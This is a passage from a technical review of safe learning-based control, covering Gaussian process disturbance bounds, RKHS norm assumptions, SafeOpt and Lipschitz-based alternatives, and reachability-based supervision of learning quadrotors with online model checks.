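The designer chooses the probability $p$ with which the interval should contain the disturbance, and the normal distribution gives $z$, which is 1.96 for 95 per cent. If the disturbance has several components, Fisac and colleagues model them as independent and combine their intervals into a box. Each interval must then contain its component with a higher probability than the box contains the whole disturbance. With two components, a 95 per cent box requires 97.5 per cent intervals, which raises $z$ to 2.24.

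They compute the bound at every point of the reachability grid and use it to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Data therefore enlarge the safe set where the vehicle has already flown. If the first interval in the table applied throughout a descent at 3 m/s, the worst downward push would be 0.67 m/s² and the vehicle would need 0.84 metres to stop, compared with 1.11 metres for the last interval.

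### Three claims about the same interval

A statement such as "the bound holds with 95 per cent probability" can mean three different things. The *pointwise* claim covers any one state chosen in advance:

$$P\big(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x)\big) \ge p \quad \text{for each } x.$$

Fisac and colleagues' bound satisfies this claim if the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly. They show that if the bound holds at a state with probability $q$, the fallback's action keeps the safety value from falling there with probability at least $q$. The probability may be higher because a disturbance outside the bound can push in a harmless direction. But the proof that the system stays safe forever requires the bound to hold everywhere on a surface around the system.

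That requires the *uniform* claim, which covers all states at once:

$$P\big(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x) \text{ for all } x\big) \ge p.$$

If the estimation errors at 100 states are independent and each state has a 95 per cent interval, the probability that all 100 intervals hold is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, or 0.6 per cent.

Correlation between the errors raises this figure. When the length scale is long, errors at neighbouring states are similar, so if one interval holds, its neighbours probably hold too. If all 100 errors were perfectly correlated, the joint probability would be 95 per cent. For a Gaussian process, the figure lies between these extremes and depends on how many length scales the region spans and where the measurements lie. Wider intervals can restore the joint guarantee. Even in the independent case, 100 intervals that extend 3.5 standard deviations on either side all hold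 with a probability of about 95 per cent.

However, a surface contains infinitely many states, and Fisac and colleagues note that numerical methods can compute the joint probability efficiently for only about 25 points. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error that noise causes at every point of a fine grid, then uses a continuity assumption to add a margin for how much that error can change between grid points.

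The risk of error also accumulates over time, because each new measurement changes the interval. Teutsch and colleagues allow step $t$ a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over infinitely many steps. By contrast, the safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) covers each iteration separately, so it gives only a weaker, per-step guarantee.

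The source of the randomness matters too. In Fisac and colleagues' analysis, the disturbance is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the 95 per cent describes a population of possible disturbances. A particular vehicle has only one. Repeating its flights produces new measurement noise but the same aerodynamics, and if its disturbance is rougher than the kernel allows for, the interval can miss it at the same place nearly every time. A guarantee for that vehicle has to treat the function as *fixed but unknown*, with chance entering only through the data:

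$$P\big(|d(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

### A multiplier for a fixed unknown function

The multiplier $\beta_t$ takes the place of $z$. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive a value that a computer can evaluate from results in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

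Extreme values of the noise must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The determinant measures how much the data have reduced uncertainty about the function. $B$ is an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, which measures how large and rough the function is relative to the kernel. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which this norm is finite.

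For the vehicle with one measurement, $R = 0.2$ m/s² and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 3.5. With $B = 2$, the multiplier is 5.5, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise interval. The bound far from the data is then about ±5.5 m/s², which leaves only about 0.5 m/s² of the full 6 m/s² thrust for braking. With $B = 3$, the bound exceeds the thrust, so the vehicle cannot safely enter regions without data.

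More measurements increase the multiplier, but they shrink the standard deviation faster at the states where the vehicle takes them. Twenty measurements at the same state raise the multiplier's second term from 3.5 to 3.9 and reduce the standard deviation there from 0.20 to 0.04, so the interval shrinks from about ±1.1 to ±0.27 m/s². If the twenty measurements came from widely separated states instead, the second term would be 8.6, because each would add new information.

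Without noise, it is easier to see why $B$ appears. The mean then passes through every measurement, and it has the smallest RKHS norm of all functions that do so. The remaining error satisfies a bound given by Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*:

$$|d(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \sigma_t(x)\sqrt{\|d\|^2 - \|\mu_t\|^2} \le \sigma_t(x)\,\|d\|.$$

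The square root is the norm of the part of $d$ that the data have not yet determined. The standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ bounds how much an undetermined part of norm 1 can contribute at $x$. Their product is the largest possible error. Since $\|d\|$ is unknown, the user must supply $B$ instead.

Noise adds the second term of the multiplier. Teutsch and colleagues point out that the standard formula applies this term to the full standard deviation even in unexplored regions, where noise contributes little to the error. They obtain tighter bounds in most of their tests by treating the two sources of error separately, but they still assume the user knows $B$.

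### Why nobody knows the RKHS norm

For a function built from finitely many copies of the kernel, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, the norm has an exact formula:

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j).$$

For other functions, *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by decomposing the function into basic waves. If $w_j$ is the weight of wave $j$ and $e_j$ is the strength the kernel gives it, then $\|f\|^2 = \sum_j w_j^2/e_j$. Smooth kernels give very little strength to high-frequency waves, so even a small high-frequency ripple adds a lot to the norm.

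A function's norm depends strongly on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues computed norms on the interval from −1 to 1 for three Matérn kernels of different smoothness. Under the roughest kernel, $x^2$ has a norm of 1.6 and $\sin(2\pi x)$ a norm of 4.5. Under the smoothest, the norms are 3.6 and 65. The function $|x|$, which has a kink at zero, has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel but no finite norm under the other two. An engineer may know that drag never exceeds 2 m/s², but that limit does not give a value for $B$.

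Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. A very large guess widens the bound until exploration stops, and it is hard to tell which guesses are large. The difficulty extends to the full safe-learning problem, where *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known limit on the norm of the disturbance, which is the gap between the true dynamics and a prior model. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for many types of noise but also assumes the norm is known.

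Exact measurements can show that $B$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. The smallest norm that fits the data is a lower limit on the true norm, but the true function could have a narrow spike between two measurements that makes its norm arbitrarily large.

A value of $B$ that is too low can easily go unnoticed, as an example from Teutsch and colleagues shows. They set $B = 1$ in a simulated control task where the unknown part of the dynamics was $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. This function is about 0.976 at $x = 0.157$ and −0.976 at $x = -0.157$. Their kernel has a length scale of about 0.07, so the values at these two points are practically unrelated under it. The squared norm is therefore at least $0.976^2 + 0.976^2 \approx 1.9$, and the norm at least 1.38. The experiment measured how often each bound left the controller a permitted action, so its results would not have revealed the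 error.

### What happens when the multiplier is too small

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for tuning a machine safely. SafeOpt models the performance of each possible setting with a Gaussian process and tries only settings it can show will perform above a safety threshold. The unknown function is performance instead of a disturbance, but the interval is the same. Every earlier implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the rigorous multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

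They first tested the interval by itself. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. They then ran Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel and checked whether the entire function lay within two standard deviations of the mean. On average, it did not for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum possible with this average, about 4,450. The bound therefore tended to fail either almost always or almost never for a given function, so a population average can mislead when applied to a single machine. The paper describes drawing the measurements from between 0 and 1 but checking the bound from −2 to 2, so many of the violations may lie where there were no data.

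In the next experiment, SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on one function, with new noise and a random safe starting point each time. At least one unsafe setting was tried in 2,862 runs when the multiplier was 2. With the rigorous multiplier, no runs were unsafe when the norm limit was set to the true norm of 10, but 1,338 (about 13 per cent) were unsafe when it was set to 2.5, although the formula was meant to keep this to at most 1 per cent. Even a correct formula therefore gives little protection if the norm limit $B$ is too low.

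These counts come from the worst case among 100 functions. The averages over all 100 are much lower and also show what is given up for safety.

| Multiplier in SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Rigorous, $B$ = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
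| Rigorous, $B$ = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Rigorous, $B$ = 20 (twice the true norm) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance compares the setting the algorithm judged best with the true optimum, both measured from the safety threshold. With the correct norm, nearly a third of runs never started exploring. None of a million runs failed, although the guarantee allowed 1 per cent to fail, which also suggests that the rigorous bound is wider than it needs to be.

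A broken bound does not always lead to an unsafe action, because the function may leave the interval on the harmless side or at a setting the algorithm never considers. This may explain why unsafe runs were much rarer on average than broken bounds, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. For a user with a single machine, the worst-function column is more relevant, since nobody can tell in advance which kind of function the machine has.

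The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale four times too long, unsafe runs occurred again even though they supplied the true norm. On one function, 943 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues' answer is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs an upper limit $L$ on the function's *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the function can change with its input, and an upper limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. After trying a setting $x_t$ and measuring $y_t$, the algorithm adds a new setting $x$ to its safe list if

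$$y_t - E - L\,\|x - x_t\| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. The proof is short. The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the function can fall by at most $L\,\|x-x_t\|$ on the way to $x$, so $f(x) \ge h$. The algorithm starts with settings that are known to be safe, and each addition preserves the safety of the whole list.

This guarantee is not probabilistic and does not depend on the kernel, the norm or the multiplier. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, and the user can adjust its multiplier freely because a bad choice can only slow the search. In the same comparison, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018 per cent of cases and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent, better than any version of SafeOpt. There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues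 suspect that it can fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they did not observe this.

Control engineers have long used the same reasoning to bound unknown dynamics. Suppose a measured disturbance of −0.3 m/s² has an error of at most 0.2 m/s², and the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of altitude. Then, one metre higher at the same speed, the disturbance must lie between −1.0 and 0.4 m/s². Intervals computed this way could replace the Gaussian process intervals in a reachability calculation, and they would hold at all states simultaneously.

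The weak point is again that the user must supply a limit, here on the function's slope. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the largest slope from the true function and added 10 per cent, so the assumption held by design. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. It cannot be measured on the machine at the start, because those measurements would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have applied a Lipschitz-based method to tuning a car's lateral control, but describes finding the limit as "not trivial". Even so, an engineer can reason about a maximum slope in physical units, which is hardly possible with an RKHS norm. Assuming a limit on the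 noise is also demanding, since normally distributed noise has no maximum.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the RKHS norm but try to estimate it. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements to within the noise, and requires $B$ to be at least their average norm plus a margin for sampling error. In examples with a true norm of 1, the required $B$ fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the data, because a function may be smooth there even if it is rough elsewhere.

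The estimate is valid only if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Their norms depend on a range of coefficients that the user chooses, so some of the original guesswork remains. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few data and the range is too small. PACSBO tuned a real inverted pendulum without a failure, but the paper leaves a proof of safety to future work.

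*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a successor. The new method generates 1,000 random functions, sorts their norms and uses a value near the top of the list as its estimate. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem gives a probability of at least 89.1 per cent that every trial in a run is safe. That figure has a confidence of 99 per cent, to allow for an unlucky draw of random functions. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. On a function with a true norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the optimum. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the norm was guessed to be 1, and explored too slowly to find the optimum when the guess was 25.

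The proof assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, which places the method "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. The guarantee therefore covers a population of functions again, and its value for a particular machine depends on whether that machine resembles the population. The 200 test functions were generated in a similar way to the random functions, so the test provides little evidence about machines that do not fit the assumption.

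Wenzel and colleagues instead use how quickly the estimate improves. As measurements become denser, the norm of the smoothest function through them rises towards the true norm, and for certain kernels there are theoretical results on how the remaining gap shrinks. They fit a curve to the rising values and extrapolate it to infinitely dense data. A second version is meant to give an upper bound by adding up the remaining increases. In 16 tests with a known answer, this upper estimate fell below the true norm only once, by about 0.002 per cent.

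The theory concerns the limit of infinitely dense data, so the method is partly heuristic on a finite data set. It also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid of up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, all of which must be safe to take. A learner that has just started exploring a physical system has no such data, so the method is better suited to functions that a computer can evaluate in advance. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a simulated chemical reactor's predictive controller, which they wanted to replace with a faster approximation. They estimated a norm of about 46, fitted the approximation to 50 points and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a grid with 100 points in each direction.

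## Supervising the learner and checking the model during operation

A disturbance bound learned from data can turn out wrong after the learner has started to rely on it. In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues proposed checking the bound against every new measurement and restricting the learner more when the two disagree. Fisac and colleagues later made the check probabilistic and tested the whole framework on quadrotors.

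### The supervision loop

The framework starts with a rough model of the machine and a disturbance bound wide enough for the designer to trust everywhere, such as ±1.5 m/s² for a small quadrotor. A computer solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for this bound and stores the safety values and the fallback controller's actions in tables. The learner then flies the machine, and the fallback takes over at the edge of the safe set. Meanwhile, the overseer collects measurements of the disturbance, called residuals. After each new batch, the overseer refits the Gaussian process, derives a new bound, solves the equation again and replaces the tables.

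Looking up a value in a table takes almost no time, so the overseer can apply the least-restrictive rule at every control step, which was 30 times a second in the 2014 flights. Updating the tables is much slower. The time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and the computer then has to solve the equation again on the whole grid. An update took Fisac and colleagues about two seconds for a model with two state variables, and larger models can take minutes. Until the update is ready, the machine depends on a bound that may already be inconsistent with newer measurements, and the online check is meant to protect it during this time.

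The machine can measure the disturbance only at states it has visited, but the safe set depends on the disturbance bound at every state. So the check would be of little use if an error anywhere in the bound invalidated the guarantee.

### Why one correct surface is enough

The bound only has to be correct on the boundary of one level set of the safety value $V$. For any level $\alpha \ge 0$, a machine that starts in the set of states where $V(x) \ge \alpha$ never leaves it if the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state on the surface $V = \alpha$ and the fallback acts there.

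1. Suppose the machine does leave. Its motion is continuous, so it must reach the surface $V = \alpha$ before it gets outside.
2. On the surface, the fallback takes the safe action, which keeps the safety value from falling under every disturbance within the bound. This follows from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.
3. The true disturbance at that state is within the bound, so the value does not fall below $\alpha$ and the machine cannot cross. This contradicts the assumption that it left.

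The argument does not depend on the bound at states inside the surface. The learner can take any action there, and the disturbance any value, because the machine must still cross the surface to leave.

Suppose the disturbance bound for the descending vehicle is 1.5 m/s², which is correct except below 0.4 metres, where a downdraught pushes with 2.5 m/s². The edge of the safe set, where $V = 0$, passes through the downdraught to the ground. A vehicle that descends at 3 m/s and starts braking at 1.0 metre could enter the downdraught at 1.9 m/s and hit the ground at 0.9 m/s. But every state on the surface $V = 0.5$ is at least half a metre above the ground, where the bound is correct. If the fallback acts on that surface instead, the vehicle never enters the downdraught.

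The overseer has to decide from measurements at a few states whether any surface can be trusted and, if so, which one, because the result does not determine this. The two papers give different rules for making the decision.

### Shrinking the allowed region

Akametalu and colleagues measure how close each residual comes to the edge of the bound. For a single disturbance component, with a bound centred on $c$ and extending $w$ on either side, their *model reliability margin* is

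$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|\hat{d} - c|}{w},$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the measured disturbance. The margin is 1 at the centre of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside. A reading of −1.4 m/s² under a bound of ±1.5 m/s² has a margin of 0.07.

The overseer also keeps a critical level $V_L$, which starts at zero. Whenever the margin falls to a threshold $\lambda_L$ or below, the overseer raises the critical level to the machine's present safety value:

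$$V_L \leftarrow \max\{V(x),\, V_L\} \quad \text{if } \lambda \le \lambda_L.$$

The learner has control only where $V(x) > V_L$, so the fallback takes over at once. Suppose the reading of −1.4 m/s² comes at an altitude of 1.0 metre and a descent of 2 m/s, where the safety value is 0.56. With the threshold of 0.1 used in the flights, the critical level rises to 0.56. In a later descent at 3 m/s, full thrust would begin at 1.56 metres instead of 1.0. The level can rise but not fall until the next model update, which resets it to zero.

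The fallback acts at every state where $V(x) \le V_L$, including all the surfaces between levels 0 and $V_L$. If the bound is correct on at least one of these surfaces, the machine cannot get past it, so the rule gives a guarantee without identifying which surface that is. The ordinary rule guarantees safety only if the bound is correct on the surface $V = 0$. A higher threshold makes the overseer react earlier, while more surfaces still lie between the machine and failure.

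However, the measurement that triggers the rule comes from a single state and does not show that a correct surface exists. If the bound is wrong everywhere, no surface qualifies and the guarantee no longer holds. The rule can also produce false alarms, each of which restricts the learner until the next update. With a bound of two standard deviations and a threshold of 0.1, the rule is triggered by any reading more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even if the Gaussian process is correct, the disturbance is that far from the mean at about 7 per cent of states, and measurement noise adds more false alarms.

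### Global and local confidence

Fisac and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability. Each new measurement updates the Gaussian process immediately, but the disturbance bound used to compute the safe set stays fixed until the next recomputation. The overseer can therefore calculate the probability, given all the data so far, that the old bound still contains the disturbance.

The *global* test applies this idea directly to the level-set result. Its confidence $\gamma(x)$ is the probability that at least one surface between level 0 and the machine's present level has a correct bound throughout:

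$$\gamma(x) = P\big(\text{for some } \alpha \in [0,V(x)]:\; d(x') \in \hat{D}(x') \text{ wherever } V(x') = \alpha\big).$$

The learner keeps control while the machine is inside the safe set and $\gamma(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, there is still a 90 per cent chance that a correct surface exists when the fallback takes over. The fallback can then keep the machine safe forever if the surface exists, and the machine may still stay safe if it doesn't. The 90 per cent figure is reliable only if the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

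A joint probability can be computed over only about 25 sample points, and the overseer has to spread them over several surfaces, so five surfaces would get five points each. Fisac and colleagues therefore suggest treating each surface separately and using the highest probability found. This allows about 25 points per surface and is cautious because it understates the true confidence.

That may be enough for a model with two state variables, where each surface is a curve. With six variables, a surface has five dimensions, and even two points along each dimension would require 32 points in total. The overseer must also repeat the calculation as the machine moves, which is demanding for an on-board computer.

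The *local* test looks only at the machine's present state:

$$\lambda(x) = P\big(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x) \mid \text{all data so far}\big).$$

This takes one evaluation of the normal distribution per disturbance component. Suppose the old data gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the 95 per cent bound is ±0.98 m/s². If new data move the mean to 0.8 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the probability that the disturbance is within the old bound falls to 73 per cent. If they move the mean only to 0.1 and the standard deviation is again 0.3, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. The fallback takes over when the probability drops below a threshold, and the learner regains control when the probability recovers. A single noisy reading has less effect than under the 2014 rule because the Gaussian process combines it with the other data.

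For the flights, Fisac and colleagues simplified the calculation by leaving the standard deviation at its old value. The confidence then cannot exceed the original 95 per cent, and any shift in the mean reduces it. In the example, the two results become 64 and 94.5 per cent, so the simplified test triggers intervention sooner.

The local test gives a guarantee only for the next moment. If the disturbance is inside the bound now, it stays inside for at least

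$$\Delta t = \frac{r}{(L_d + L_{\hat{D}})\,C_f},$$

where $r$ is its distance from the nearest edge of the bound, $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{D}}$ limit how fast the disturbance and the bound change from state to state, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state itself changes. With $r = 0.5$ m/s², both Lipschitz constants at 0.5 and $C_f = 10$, roughly the rate in free fall, $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds. During that time, the fallback can keep the safety value from falling. After that, the machine may be in a region where the bound is wrong, and the test has not examined any surface that could stop it.

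Fisac and colleagues therefore call the local test a heuristic for keeping the machine out of unexplored and possibly unsafe regions. It can warn of a danger only if the measured disturbance starts to change before the danger becomes unavoidable. If the disturbance jumps from harmless to overwhelming within a few centimetres, the first abnormal reading may come too late for the machine to avoid the danger.

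### The quadrotor flights

In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, described earlier, the learner started with all its control weights at zero under a bound of ±1.5 m/s² and never crashed. The model check and recomputation were off, so this flight tested only the safe set and the fallback. The target altitude alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb towards the target, and by 60 seconds the fallback was intervening only during the steepest part of each descent.

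The next flight used the same starting bound but a hand-tuned initial controller, with checking and recomputation on. After 10 seconds of data, the overseer computed a new bound and a second safe set. The measurements were too few for an accurate bound, and the new safe set was too large. Soon afterwards, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the new bound. The local confidence dropped, and the fallback kept the vehicle away from the ground several times. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. The check caused no interventions after that.

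Akametalu and colleagues had seen the same problem in their first test. Their quadrotor followed a reference trajectory that deliberately led outside the permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 2.8 metres. A first run with a cautious bound went as expected, but the safe set learned from it was too large. Five seconds into the second run, the overseer shrank the allowed region after a reading near the edge of the bound, and it shrank the region several more times before the run ended safely. The third safe set again lay between the first two. Neither paper reports flying with the oversized set and no check, so it is not known whether the vehicle would have crashed. But the problem occurred in both tests, which suggests that the first update from sparse data is particularly risky.

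Both papers also compared flights with and without the check. Akametalu and colleagues used a bound ten times smaller than in their first test. With this bound and no check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check on, the overseer immediately detected residuals outside the bound. They stayed outside, so it kept shrinking the allowed region until the vehicle was at the grid point with the highest safety value. It then learned a new bound and computed a safe set similar in size to the cautious one from the first test. The theorem did not cover this flight because the bound was wrong everywhere, but the fallback worked because moving toward higher safety values was still a sensible response.

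Fisac and colleagues compared flights of a lighter quadrotor with and without the check, using a bound of ±2 m/s². The quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down trajectory, and after about 45 seconds they switched on a fan near the ground. The fan blew mainly sideways, so the quadrotor had to use part of its thrust to hold its position and attitude, which disturbed its vertical motion. Without the check, it struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again when the trajectory returned to the affected region. With the check, the fallback kept it out of that region for the rest of the flight. Recomputation was off in both flights, so the system never learned whether the quadrotor could fly safely near the fan.

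The two papers report eight flights, totalling roughly eleven minutes. The comparisons show that a computed safe set can fail on a real machine when its bound is wrong, and that the check can prevent the resulting crashes, but there are too few flights to estimate reliably how often it would do so. None of the five flights with the check on violated the constraints, but at 95 per cent confidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent per flight.

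The disturbances were also favourable to the check. The fan's effect grew as the vehicle approached the ground, which gave the overseer time to react, and the error in the reduced bound was detectable from the start. Fisac and colleagues describe the fan test as "strong evidence" that the local check works as a best-effort measure in more general conditions. A single pair of flights with one gradual disturbance seems too little evidence for that conclusion.

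### Recomputing the safe set faster

Shrinking the allowed region is meant to be temporary, so much of the later work aims to compute a new safe set faster. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, start each calculation from the previous safety values instead of from the constraint set. If the bound has changed only a little, the old values are close to the answer. Earlier proofs show that the result is either exact or too cautious. The paper also solves the problem on a coarse grid first and then refines it.

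They repeated the fan experiment in simulation, with a starting bound of ±0.3 m/s² and wind of up to about 3 m/s² near the floor. The new method updated the safe set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for recomputation from scratch. This made little difference to the total wait, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. The simulated wind pushed the vehicle upwards, so the new safe set let the vehicle fly low again. The shrinking rule had reacted to a helpful disturbance because it measures only how unexpected a reading is. Noise also triggered the rule occasionally when there was no wind.

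Herbert and colleagues split the model of a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables into three smaller parts. An update then took 3.3 minutes on average, which made it possible to recompute the model's safe region during a flight. During each update, however, the vehicle had to stay in a reduced region whose safety depended on the old bound being correct on some surface.

Akametalu's thesis describes a way to correct individual safety values without refitting the model or solving the whole equation. It borrows *temporal-difference learning* from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. When the fallback acts in state $x$ and the machine moves to $x^+$, the update is

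$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \eta\,\big[\min\{l(x),\, V(x^+)\} - V(x)\big],$$

where $l(x)$ is the present margin to failure and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose $V(x) = 0$ and the disturbance turns out weaker than the worst case, so the machine reaches a state with value 0.05. With $\eta = 1$ and a larger present margin, $V(x)$ rises to 0.05, and the state moves from the edge of the safe set to its interior.

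The method updates only while the fallback is in control, so the set changes gradually and only where the machine goes. It relies on the original wide bound for safety while it learns. It also assumes that the disturbance at a given state is always the same, so a brief lull in the wind could make it wrongly enlarge the set.

Other methods are designed to prevent an update from making the safe set too large. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) constructs safe sets using only recorded motion and a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If the constant is correct, every computed set lies inside the true safe set, including the first one based on sparse data. The calculation still needs a grid, and the amount of computation also grows in proportion to the number of data points.

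*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes new data about an unchanged system from data about a system that has changed. If the system is unchanged, the new model must still allow all the behaviour the old one allowed, so its uncertainty cannot shrink. After a change, the new model must cover all the new behaviour but may drop some of the old. For the quadrotor, the rule for an unchanged system would have prevented the oversized second safe set, but it would also have kept the safe set from ever growing beyond the cautious initial one.

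### Preparing safe sets in advance

A designer who knows what might change can do the heavy calculation before operation. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat quantities such as the wind limit or the available steering as extra state variables that stay constant. A neural network learns the safety value for all settings of these quantities, and during operation the machine looks up the value for the current conditions. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies this approach to robots near people, with confidence in the model of human behaviour as one of the parameters.

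In one of Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal's simulations, a vehicle had to avoid a pursuer when a fault cut its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. Without an update, the vehicle kept heading for its goal and later collided. With the update, it began evading immediately and narrowly escaped. But even an instant update cannot restore safety if the change itself has made failure unavoidable. Here, the fault had already put the vehicle outside its new safe set, and it escaped only because full steering returned in time.

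Robots also need new safe sets when their surroundings change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) considers robots that keep discovering new obstacles and finds that repeating reachability analysis for each one takes too much computation. The safety value can never exceed the current margin to an obstacle, so the networks learn only how much to subtract from that margin. Even if the subtraction is inaccurate, the predicted safe set cannot include an obstacle the robot has detected, but it may include states from which the robot can no longer stop in time.

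Looking up a safe set for the present wind can be dangerous when the wind differs from place to place. Each stored set assumes that its disturbance limit will continue to hold, but a drone descending between buildings may fly into much stronger wind. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, treat this variation across space as a disturbance that grows over time. If the wind changes by at most $L_d$ per unit of distance in the state space and the state changes at a rate of at most $M$, the wind acting on the drone cannot increase faster than $L_d M$. The same reasoning limits the local test to the next moment. They use this bound to plan a return to a refuge, such as the open sky above the buildings, where the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind.

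The filter uses recent measurements of how quickly the disturbance is changing, because assuming the fastest possible increase everywhere would be very restrictive. The simulated tests used 50 randomly generated wind fields. The versions in the table computed their safety values on a grid.

| Method | Runs with a safety violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a set for the present wind | 96% | 1.09 |
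| Assume the strongest wind everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Allow for growing wind | 2% | 0.78 |

The worst-case method was safe partly because the drone often never left the refuge. When the safety values came from a neural network instead of the grid, violations under the new method rose to 34 per cent, many of them in places without wind. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of this increase to errors in the learned values.

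Tonkens and colleagues then flew small drones among stacked boxes, using a six-variable model and learned safety values. The drones crashed in four of five trials when the system looked up a set for the current disturbance, and in none of five with the new method. The drones were too sensitive to uneven gusts to be tested in real wind, so the researchers simulated the disturbance by altering the position and motion readings sent to the controller.

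## Enlarging the safe region by exploring inside it

A learner that stays inside a region known to be safe can collect data only there, so it has to judge whether states outside it are safe before visiting them. In the quadrotor experiments, these judgments were a by-product of refitting the disturbance bound, and the first safe set learned from sparse data was too large. Other algorithms are designed to enlarge the safe region. They use data from safe states to certify a few new ones, visit those, and repeat.

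### SafeOpt

In the simplest case, such as an engineer tuning a controller, each trial uses one setting $x$, and the next trial can use any other setting. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for this problem, SafeOpt, which Fiedler and colleagues later tested. The unknown performance $f(x)$ must be at least $h$ in every trial. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $f$ and one or more settings known to be safe.

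After each trial, a Gaussian process gives an interval for the performance of every setting, with lower end $\ell_t(x)$ and upper end $u_t(x)$. SafeOpt certifies a new setting $x'$ if some certified setting $x$ satisfies

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,\|x-x'\| \ge h.$$

Suppose the lower end at $x = 0$ is 0.6 above the threshold and $L = 2$. Performance can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.3 of 0 is safe. If SafeOpt then tries 0.3 and finds a lower end 0.3 above the threshold, it can certify settings up to 0.45.

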